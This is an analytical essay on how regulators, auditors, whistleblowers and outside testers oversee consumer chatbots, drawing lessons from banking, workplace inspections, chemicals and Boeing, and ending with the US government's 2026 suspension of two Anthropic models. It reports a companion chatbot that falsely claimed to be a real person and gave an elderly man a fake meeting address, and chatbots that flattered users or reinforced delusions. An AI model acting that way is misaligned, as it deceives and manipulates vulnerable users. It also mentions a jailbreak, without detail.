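The FTC also wanted data on how people use companion chatbots. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) lists the time each age group spends with them, the characters each group likes best, and how often conversations with minors become sexual. Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety* adds that the companies had to supply statistics on sensitive conversations with minors. With answers from seven companies, the FTC could make comparisons that no single company can.

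The public hasn't yet benefited from the FTC's study of chatbots. In June 2026 the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said its forthcoming report could give lawmakers evidence for debates that now depend on anecdotes (Miller and Swift, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, 2026). The FTC seems not to have published the report by early December, almost 15 months after it issued the orders. New York and California have passed laws on chatbots and children without the report's findings.

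Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, was much faster. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* describes compulsory notices that eSafety sent to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi on 16 October 2025. The regulator published the results in March 2026. None of the four had robust age checks, and three did not direct users who mentioned self-harm to crisis support. Chub AI and Nomi told eSafety that they had no dedicated trust and safety staff. They also failed to test adequately for misuse of their products, according to Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*.

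Anyone could have found the weak age checks by downloading the apps, but only the companies could say how many safety staff they had. The Australian report shows that a regulator can publish something useful within five months, though the comparison with the FTC is a little unfair because the FTC questioned more companies, including some of the largest in the world.

A regulator also learns only what it asks about. The FTC's orders concentrated on children and teenagers. US Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026), in *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*, asked it to consider older people as well. They cited the case of Mr Wongbandue, who had retired early after a stroke. A companion chatbot repeatedly told him that it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet.

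The FTC has since begun a separate investigation of consumer risks at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, which it confirmed at the end of September 2026. The agency declined to give details (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). It was reportedly preparing to demand documents and testimony from executives (Slashdot, 2026, *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks*).

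In the EU, AI companies must document certain information, AP reported. This duty may be as valuable as the AI Office's power to interview employees, because a regulator can demand a test result only if the company recorded it.

### Employees who come forward

An employee can tell a regulator which documents to ask for. If someone at X had noticed that Grok was missing from the risk reports, a message to the Commission could have alerted it to the omission before the scandal. Holyoak said she had encouraged the FTC to study companion chatbots after reports that employees had warned their companies about how little they were doing for young users.

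The EU and New York have confidential channels for such warnings, and the EU has opened another for people who use AI products. Georgetown Law wants companies to tell their staff and contractors how to take a safety concern to a state attorney general or another regulator without retaliation. Telling them would cost a company almost nothing, and many employees probably don't know they can report concerns this way.

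A whistleblower's identity is hard to keep confidential at a company with a tiny safety team. If only three people knew about a failed test, their manager can easily guess who reported it. Whistleblowers may also misunderstand what colleagues in other departments are doing, or have a grudge. A regulator should therefore treat a tip as a reason to demand records, and use those records to decide whether the company did anything wrong.

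### What outside testers can find out

Researchers can learn a lot by using a product as a customer would. In Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers sent more than 4,000 prompts from accounts they had set up, about half before OpenAI launched its teen version in August and half after. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Bonifacic reported that ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33% of those cases before the launch and 23% after it.

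The testers could not tell why the figure fell. The new teen settings might not be to blame, because OpenAI might have changed the underlying model between July and September. OpenAI knows which model was running each day, but the testers did not, a limitation Common Sense Media acknowledged.

The argument over parental alerts shows the same problem. When Common Sense Media sent OpenAI a draft reporting that its new test accounts had produced no alerts, the company replied that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. OpenAI then added this to its help page. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less than three hours, others for longer.

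Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said that employees also review every flagged conversation before the company alerts a parent. So when no alert arrived, the software might have missed the messages, a reviewer might have decided against an alert, or the feature might not yet have been active. OpenAI also suggested that a technical fault might have caused delays. The testers knew only that no alert had come, while OpenAI could probably find the cause by checking its records for a dozen accounts.

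Even a perfect test would leave other questions open. When OpenAI launched the teen version, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked their accounts, how long alerts took to arrive and how often the system missed one. They also asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age. OpenAI published some figures on the day Common Sense Media's report came out. It said that fewer than 2% of teenage users spent more than three consecutive hours on ChatGPT. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, that could be close to 2 million people.

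Outside tests are better at checking whether a chatbot's behaviour has improved, and independent researchers broadly support OpenAI on this point. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. Transluce, a non-profit lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence.

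Governments can also test models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute has done this by agreement with companies, although it is best known for studying dangers such as cyberattacks. A government tester with early access could spend weeks talking to a new chatbot while posing as a lonely teenager. This would catch some faults before release, but the tester would not learn how many real teenagers use the chatbot this way.

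### Staff and expertise

When the EU's new AI rules took effect in August 2026, the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to AP. They have to cover companies from start-ups to OpenAI and China's DeepSeek, and subjects from chemical weapons to sexually explicit images. OpenAI alone has about 200 people working on safety, according to Zico Kolter. Companies can also usually pay AI engineers far more than a public body can.

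A company always has better access to its own product, but it may employ too few safety staff to use that access. Vergnolle cites reports that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. The AI Office's new recruits alone would outnumber that team by more than ten to one.

Regulators are also at less of a disadvantage in judging everyday harms than in judging how a model works inside. It takes a machine-learning engineer to find the reward signal that made a chatbot flatter people, but a psychiatrist is better placed to judge whether the chatbot answered a suicidal person well. OpenAI itself had to look outside the company for this knowledge, and more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, rated responses or advised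 it in other ways. Common Sense Media managed with a much smaller panel, which a regulator could surely afford.

These experts often disagree. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Regulators' experts would presumably disagree about as often, so one doubtful answer is weak evidence against a product, though hundreds would be much stronger evidence.

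Experts also need to see the tests behind a product's safety scores. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92% between two versions of GPT-5. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable responses from the newer version than from GPT-4o. The two results come from different comparisons, so the gap between them doesn't prove that the automated test is too easy, but a psychiatrist who has only the scores can't tell whether it is. Willison (2025), a software developer, complained that a later OpenAI safety report contained "vanishingly little detail" about what such tests measure.

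### Auditors, and who pays them

In a third-party audit, a body other than the company or the regulator examines the company's safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for AI companies. It proposes that auditors interview staff and see the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power and records of safety decisions. The audits would cover addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm, as well as cyberattacks and theft.

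The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the minimum for companies with highly capable models. At level 2, auditors would see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important.

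Because a chatbot can change in any week, Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding, and the finding would expire when those conditions no longer held. For example, if an auditor approved a companion app on the assumption that it forgot conversations after a week, the approval would end when the company gave the app a longer memory. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring, and would review the product again after a major release or a serious incident.

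The biggest weakness of outside audits is that the company usually pays for them. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from an AI company and expects to keep the contract for five years, for a total of $10 million. If a harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor $3 million on average. A soft report that hides a serious fault might have a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $20 million in lost business. The average loss is then $1 million, so the auditor loses less money by going easy on the company.

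To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and require a waiting period when people move between auditing and industry. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One possibility is for companies to pay into a common fund and a public body to choose the auditor. In the example, this would remove the $3 million cost of an honest report.

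Taking a company's money doesn't always make a critic lenient. AP's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The group still gave ChatGPT for Teens its worst rating. But it also depends on the trust of parents, who may never have heard of a specialist audit firm.

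Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that might get more work from it, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. That is a reason to want whoever audits the auditors to be independent of them, though it doesn't make their ideas wrong. The proposal covers only companies whose models are at most about a year behind the best, so it could miss an app like Nomi, where eSafety found no safety staff.

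### The access that would help most

Regulators don't need a copy of everything a company knows. For everyday harms, a few kinds of record would answer most of the open questions:

- monthly estimates of users in distress, by age group, with the error rates and a warning whenever the method changes
- a random sample of flagged conversations, without names, for clinicians whom the regulator chooses
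- the times at which the software flagged a teenager's message, an employee reviewed it and a parent received an alert
- the results of A/B tests, including the unflattering ones
- internal research on whether long sessions and long-term memory make a chatbot more sycophantic, which Georgetown Law wants companies to publish
- a list of every AI feature in the service, so that a company can't leave one out of its risk report

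The sample of flagged conversations could be quite small. If clinicians read 1,000 conversations flagged by the invented detection system, they would confirm about 770 as real cases at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, 550 at 0.1%, and only 90 at 0.2%. They could easily tell whether an estimate of 1.7 million people or one of 200,000 was closer. Missed cases would be harder to find because they would make up only about 3 in every 10,000 unflagged users.

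Privacy is the best reason to limit this access. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and many would hate for a government official to read them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarise it. Neither method fully protects privacy, since a conversation can identify someone even without a name. But OpenAI's employees already read flagged conversations from teenagers, so the question is partly whether anyone independent should be able to check their work.

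Small companies may have no records to give a regulator. A company without safety staff has probably never counted its suicidal users, and a regulator would have to require it to start.

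## Evidence from banking, aviation, chemicals and workplace safety

Older industries have decades of records on the harm they cause. US factories have had to report toxic emissions since 1987, insurers record injured workers' claims, and share prices show how badly each bank did in a crisis. Researchers have used these records to study powerful risk officers, random inspections, voluntary codes and legally required plans. There seems to be no comparable study of AI companies, so the older results are the best available guide to how much each kind of control might achieve.

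### Banks with powerful risk officers

A bank's risk managers have to restrain colleagues who earn bonuses by taking risks, which puts them in much the same position as a chatbot maker's safety team. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether banks came through the financial crisis better if their risk managers had more power. They studied 72 of the 100 largest US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. They scored each company every year on six points:

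- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

They then looked at tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had 10.64% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, their tail risk was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the method. The average bank's shares fell 4.7% on one of these bad days, so a score one standard deviation higher would mean a fall of 4.1% to 4.4% instead, a useful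 but fairly small improvement.

The main weakness of the study is that cautious banks may both take fewer risks and appoint stronger risk officers, so the officers may not be the main reason for the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this explanation, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk lasts. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade and did not strengthen it any faster.

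The researchers tried to separate the two explanations. They compared each bank with itself in different years, which removes the effect of any permanent culture, and found that stronger risk management still went with lower risk. Banks of similar size also tended to strengthen their risk management at the same time after 1998, so the researchers could predict part of a bank's score from what its peers had done, which had little to do with its own caution. Stronger risk management again went with lower risk. They concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not fully explain the link, though they thought both explanations were partly true.

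Giving someone the title of chief risk officer seems to achieve little by itself. The share of the banks with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, when the banking system nearly collapsed. During the crisis, lower tail risk was associated mainly with having an experienced and active risk committee on the board, and less with how well the bank paid its risk officer. If AI companies are similar, the expertise of a committee such as OpenAI's SSC may matter more than the rank of the head of safety.

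### Inspections by lottery

California's workplace-safety regulator chooses some companies in dangerous industries for inspection at random. This is useful to researchers because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, which can make inspected companies look worse than others even if inspections help. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected companies with 409 similar uninspected ones and followed both groups from 1996 to 2006.

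Injuries fell by about 9.5% after a workplace inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. Researchers found no effect on jobs, payroll, sales, credit ratings or the chance of going out of business. Levine (2012) told Congress that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

Although a lottery selected companies for inspection, the comparison was not fully random. The researchers did not know which companies had been in the lottery, so they had to match the inspected companies with others in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected companies they visited. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated the evidence as moderate. But injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections,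 which makes it more likely that the inspections caused the difference.

According to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, the same team later studied a large randomised trial of federal inspections at workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. In a 2023 article, the researchers estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. This is similar to their earlier estimate, which is reassuring because the later experiment was better.

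### A voluntary code without penalties

The US chemical industry had a terrible reputation in the 1980s, particularly after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 its trade association created Responsible Care, a code with more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Each company set its own targets and could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for breaking the code.

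King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size and type. Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business, and then improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in those years, so a member could honestly report progress while falling behind its competitors.

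The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that the programme failed to help. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so this test had little power to detect an effect of membership.

Later studies of the programme had mixed results. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants and allowed for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that the code prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. A different method gave only 0.66, a fall of roughly 15%. Both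 estimates suggest that the code helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. In the incentive formula, the company bears a larger share of the harm from an accident. A voluntary code for AI companies might likewise work better against an agent that deletes customers' files than against a companion app that slowly makes people dependent on it.

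In 2005 the trade association began to require independent certification, the closest of these examples to the third-party audits that some people want for AI. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,460 plants. Certification may have had an effect too small for these studies to detect. It may also be that the auditors mainly checked whether companies had the right procedures, and that those procedures did not require them to emit less.

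The American nuclear industry had much more success with self-regulation, according to research that King and Lenox cite. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects the plants of a small group of companies that hardly compete with one another. A public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backs up the institute. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered the plant to shut down. The most the chemical association could do was expel a member, and it never did.

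### Required plans and self-policing

Some American states went further than a voluntary code and required factories to plan how they would reduce pollution. Each factory had to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures. This is a simple version of the management-based regulation that supporters of supervised self-regulation favour.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used a sample of about 31,000 plants to compare those in the 14 states that adopted planning laws with those elsewhere. Plants under these laws reduced their toxic releases by nearly 30% more than the others and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* studied state programmes and a 1990 federal law, and found strong evidence that such measures can affect pollution.

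The main weakness of Bennear's comparison is that states chose whether to pass these laws. A state whose voters care about pollution may also pressure factories in other ways. Factories also report their own emissions, so some of the improvement may have come from better estimates. Even so, the comparison is encouraging evidence that a company can learn something from a plan it would not have written voluntarily.

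The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a programme that can lower a company's penalty for a violation if the company finds and reports it, fixes the problem and commits to monitoring itself for violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used records from industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to examine which companies kept that commitment. Plants were more likely to keep it if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and much less likely if they had poor compliance records. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

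They also found that companies were less likely to keep a commitment made under an explicit threat of punishment. If AI companies behave the same way, OpenAI may be less likely to keep a safety promise it makes while attorneys general are threatening to sue than one it makes unprompted. But the study was not an experiment. Regulators may threaten the companies they trust least, and those companies might have broken their promises even without the threat.

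### The Boeing engineers who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to represent the government when they make these decisions. About 1,400 people were involved in 2021. An AI law could use the same arrangement and give a chatbot company's staff the legal power to certify that a product is safe.

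Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and badly damaged confidence in this arrangement. In both crashes, a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had made that system much riskier by redesigning it during development, and Boeing employees signed off on the final design, according to Aviación al Día (2021). Critics in Congress said that managers had put undue pressure on staff who were approving work for the FAA (Fortune, 2024).

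Surveys suggest that the pressure eased after the crashes but did not disappear. The Spokesman-Review reported the results of two surveys by Boeing, and Levin, in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, reported one by the regulator:

| Year | Who ran the survey | What the employees said |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Boeing | 44% reported undue pressure from management; 37% were concerned about retaliation |
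| 2021 | FAA | 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence |
| 2022 | Boeing | 49% said interference had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% said it was worse |

The FAA's figure is uncertain because the agency interviewed only 32 people, 11 of whom raised concerns. The surveys also asked different questions, so the fall from 44% to 35% doesn't show a trend. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reported that 24.1% of respondents expressed some concern in a survey Boeing commissioned from an outside firm.

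Boeing replied that it had told managers to give these employees the same respect they would give the regulator, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. Shepardson, a Reuters reporter, wrote in 2020 that the FAA had also proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million for pressuring these workers. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $6.6 million, about an hour's revenue, over several violations, including undue pressure.

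In 2020, Congress passed a law that strengthened the FAA's oversight and put the agency in charge of the delegated employees, according to Senator Maria Cantwell (Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, 2024). The law also ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The review panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, conducted over 250 interviews and made 53 recommendations (FAA, 2024).

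The panel credited Boeing with changing who managed these employees, which had reduced the opportunities for interference. But it warned that the new structure "still allows opportunities for retaliation to occur", especially through pay and the ranking that decides who goes on furlough, according to The Air Current. An engineer may have the legal power to reject a design and still depend on Boeing for next year's salary. An AI safety team with a veto could likewise depend on its employer for pay.

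A more recent company survey covered Boeing's staff in general. In May 2024, only 47% responded favourably to a statement that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024). A door panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight that January. Investigators found that bolts were missing after repairs at the factory, so the incident is stronger evidence about Boeing's manufacturing than about the engineers who approve its designs.

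Giving the decisions back to the FAA would not remove the pressure either. In a survey, the agency's own aviation-safety staff reported strong pressure from industry, according to *FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers*. Only a quarter of the more than 7,000 people invited responded, and staff with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Whistleblowers also told the Senate Commerce Committee that FAA offices that oversee manufacturers were understaffed.

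The Boeing case is weaker evidence than the studies of banks and inspections because there is no similar company without delegation to compare Boeing with. Delegation had also existed for decades while flying became extremely safe. The case does show that giving company employees public authority does not make them independent.

### Whether one control replaces the other

Internal and external controls can strengthen each other, but a company or regulator may also use one as an excuse to neglect the other. Suppose a chatbot maker's safety team catches 60 of every 100 serious faults before launch, and a regulator's testers catch 30% of the rest. Then 28 reach users, compared with 40 without the regulator. But suppose the company cuts its safety team because it expects the regulator to find the problems, and the smaller team catches only 40. The regulator still catches 30% of the rest, so 42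 faults reach users, two more than with the original team and no regulator.

The regulator can also make this mistake if its staff read only the safety team's reports, because they will then miss every fault that the team missed. The FAA relied on Boeing's employees partly because they knew the aircraft best, but relying on them made it harder for the agency to notice when they were wrong.

Overall, the evidence suggests that in-house controls and outside regulation work better together. The EPA's close attention made companies more likely to keep their promises to police themselves. Self-regulation worked in the nuclear industry, where a strong public regulator backed it, but the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had no such backing and did not reduce pollution. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two industries differ in many other ways.

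The bank study offers similar evidence. Government agencies supervised all of these banks, but those with stronger risk management took fewer dangerous risks. Internal control therefore seems to reduce risk beyond what supervision achieves. But Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with more capital to absorb losses tended to have weaker risk management, which suggests that one safeguard can sometimes replace another.

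Regulators often want internal controls to replace some of their own work. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) pointed out that agencies turn to self-policing partly because they lack the resources to enforce the law everywhere. Toffel and Short found that the EPA shifted its attention away from companies that had reported their own violations. Those companies did improve, so inspectors could reasonably spend more time elsewhere. But the EPA could easily take this too far, because companies were more likely to keep their promises when it was watching. A sensible compromise would be to inspect a company with a good safety team less often, but at random times and without relying on the team's own tests.

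### How far the comparison with AI goes

The bank study would be fairly easy to repeat for AI companies if they published the same facts as the banks. Researchers could record whether the head of safety is among the five best-paid executives, how often the board's safety committee meets and whether any member has treated suicidal patients. Public companies in the United States must disclose their top executives' pay, but many AI companies are private.

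Measuring the results would be far harder for consumer AI. Most injured workers know they are injured and their insurance claims leave a record, whereas people who become dependent on a chatbot may not realise it, and nobody files a claim. King and Lenox could study pollution only because American factories had to report it publicly, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

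Even OpenAI's estimates of users in distress are probably too rough to detect an effect as small as the one in California. In the earlier example of a detection system, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.11% lowers the estimated share of users in distress by about 8%, nearly as large as the drop in injuries from an inspection. Researchers would need clinicians to check a large sample of conversations before and after each inspection.

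There are also too few large AI companies for a study like California's. Levine and colleagues studied 409 inspected companies, while only a handful of chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. Few regulators ever find out whether their inspections work, but an AI regulator could still do so by choosing at random which smaller companion apps to inspect, or which features of a large product to inspect each month.

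If an inspector tells a factory to put a guard on a saw, the guard will probably still be there next year, whereas a chatbot's next update could undo a fix within weeks. But a fix to a chatbot reaches every user, while a workplace inspection in California protects the workers at one site. Inspecting a chatbot might therefore achieve more at first than inspecting a factory, but regulators would have to repeat the inspection much more often.

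A duty to plan fits a changing product better because it can apply to every new version. The 737 MAX's flight-control system became much riskier in a redesign, so an assessment of the earlier design would have been falsely reassuring. On a much smaller scale, tests of the previous version could not have revealed the problem with OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its chatbot flatter users. A planning law for chatbots would need to define which changes require a new assessment. Otherwise, companies would either repeat the whole process for every trivial edit or skip it for important ones.

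The bank results may also overstate how well in-house safety teams would work at AI companies, because the study measured losses to the banks' own shareholders. Preventing those losses protects a company's owners, whereas a chatbot's safety team often has to protect users at the owners' expense, for instance by removing a feature that lonely people love and pay for. Better workplace safety also saves employers money on injury claims. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution, and accidents are expensive for companies.

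Bennear's study is the main exception. Most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on people outside the factory, yet state laws that required factories to write plans still seem to have reduced emissions. Emotional dependence also mostly harms someone other than the company, in this case the user, so this result may be the most relevant one for companion apps. But factories also had to report their emissions every year, so anyone could see whether the plans were working. A law that made companion apps write plans without counting the users in trouble would include only one of the two requirements that factories in those states faced.

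## Should a government be able to block a release?

A company can write a safety plan, pass a random inspection and still launch a product that officials consider dangerous. To prevent that, the government would need the power to stop a launch, which safety teams also want. EU and Chinese authorities can already take AI products off the market, and an Italian order led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from Italy for four weeks in 2023. The United States has no law designed for this, but in June 2026 its government forced Anthropic to take two models offline, one of which was available to hundreds of millions of people.

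### How Washington took two models offline

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When Anthropic wanted to admit more companies that spring, the White House refused, and Anthropic complied. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thezvi doubted that the White House had any legal power to refuse. The refusal might have been about security or about relations with the European Union, which had been pressing for access for its own companies.

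On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order to set up a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers could choose whether to take part, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. The White House also said it was not imposing mandatory licensing (Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*).

Ten days later the government in effect imposed a licence on one company. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. Amazon warned officials about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release but did not persuade it, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic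 had 90 minutes to act, Axios reported.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before it let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary (Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

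Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. American and British officials had reviewed Fable before its launch, according to CEPA, a think tank. But *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials were also worried about a China-linked group with access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. If that was the real concern, the order looks more reasonable, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders judge.

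On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that he lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review by his department. Customers got Fable back the next day, nearly three weeks after losing it.

### What the interventions rested on

Lutnick relied on two parts of export law. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence when its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, lawyers at Mayer Brown called the use of these powers novel.

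Using Fable from abroad may not count as an export. Someone in Toronto who asks it a question receives an answer, not a copy of the model, and the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill now in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power in June. The rule on military intelligence also applies to particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered the whole world.

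The department could reply that access may eventually give away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model enough questions to train its own on the answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, considered this argument and still found the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

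The two later measures avoided this problem because neither required anything of companies. The evaluation framework rests on Trump's executive order, which made participation voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump described as "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The accord sets no consequences for breaches, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

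The companies promised four layers of control: internal safeguards, an "empowered" internal team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*). This structure resembles the three lines of defence with an auditor added. The internal team must make sure problems get fixed, but the accord does not give it the power to stop a release. The safeguards focus on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems rather than everyday harms.

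The accord may be less voluntary than it sounds. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

### The case for a public stop button

A government can bind every company at once. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone because less careful rivals might carry on, and an order covering all comparable models would remove that reason. A statute is also harder to undo than a safety team's veto, which a new chief executive can quickly abolish. Lutnick's order had neither advantage. It applied to one company, although Anthropic said its rivals' models could do the same thing, and it lasted only as long as he wanted.

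The government may also know something the company doesn't, for instance from its intelligence services. Companies and officials can also disagree in good faith about a risk, as Anthropic and the government may have done in June. If officials can only ask a company to wait, the company makes the final decision in every such disagreement, even when it is wrong.

A veto would cause less delay if companies could launch unless officials objected, because most releases would go ahead on time. If companies needed permission before every launch, officials would have to approve products that can change in any week, and users would wait for harmless improvements. The government acted very quickly in June, though partly because it did not have to explain itself. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, told Axios that officials should assess the most capable models inside each company regularly,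 perhaps every quarter, instead of treating the public release as the main checkpoint. That would give officials more time to gather evidence before a launch.

### The objection from free speech

The Cato Institute argues that the executive can now remove a model from the market on a whim. No statute sets a threshold of danger, officials don't have to publish their reasons, and a company has no clear way to appeal. Much of what people do with AI is speech protected by the First Amendment, so a president could use this power to punish a company for a chatbot that seemed "too woke" or spread what the government considered misinformation.

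If a chatbot gave unflattering answers about a president's record, officials who wanted to block it for that reason could cite a jailbreak instead, since every current model seems to have one. They could then withhold the details on grounds of national security. The company might suspect the real motive but could hardly prove it.

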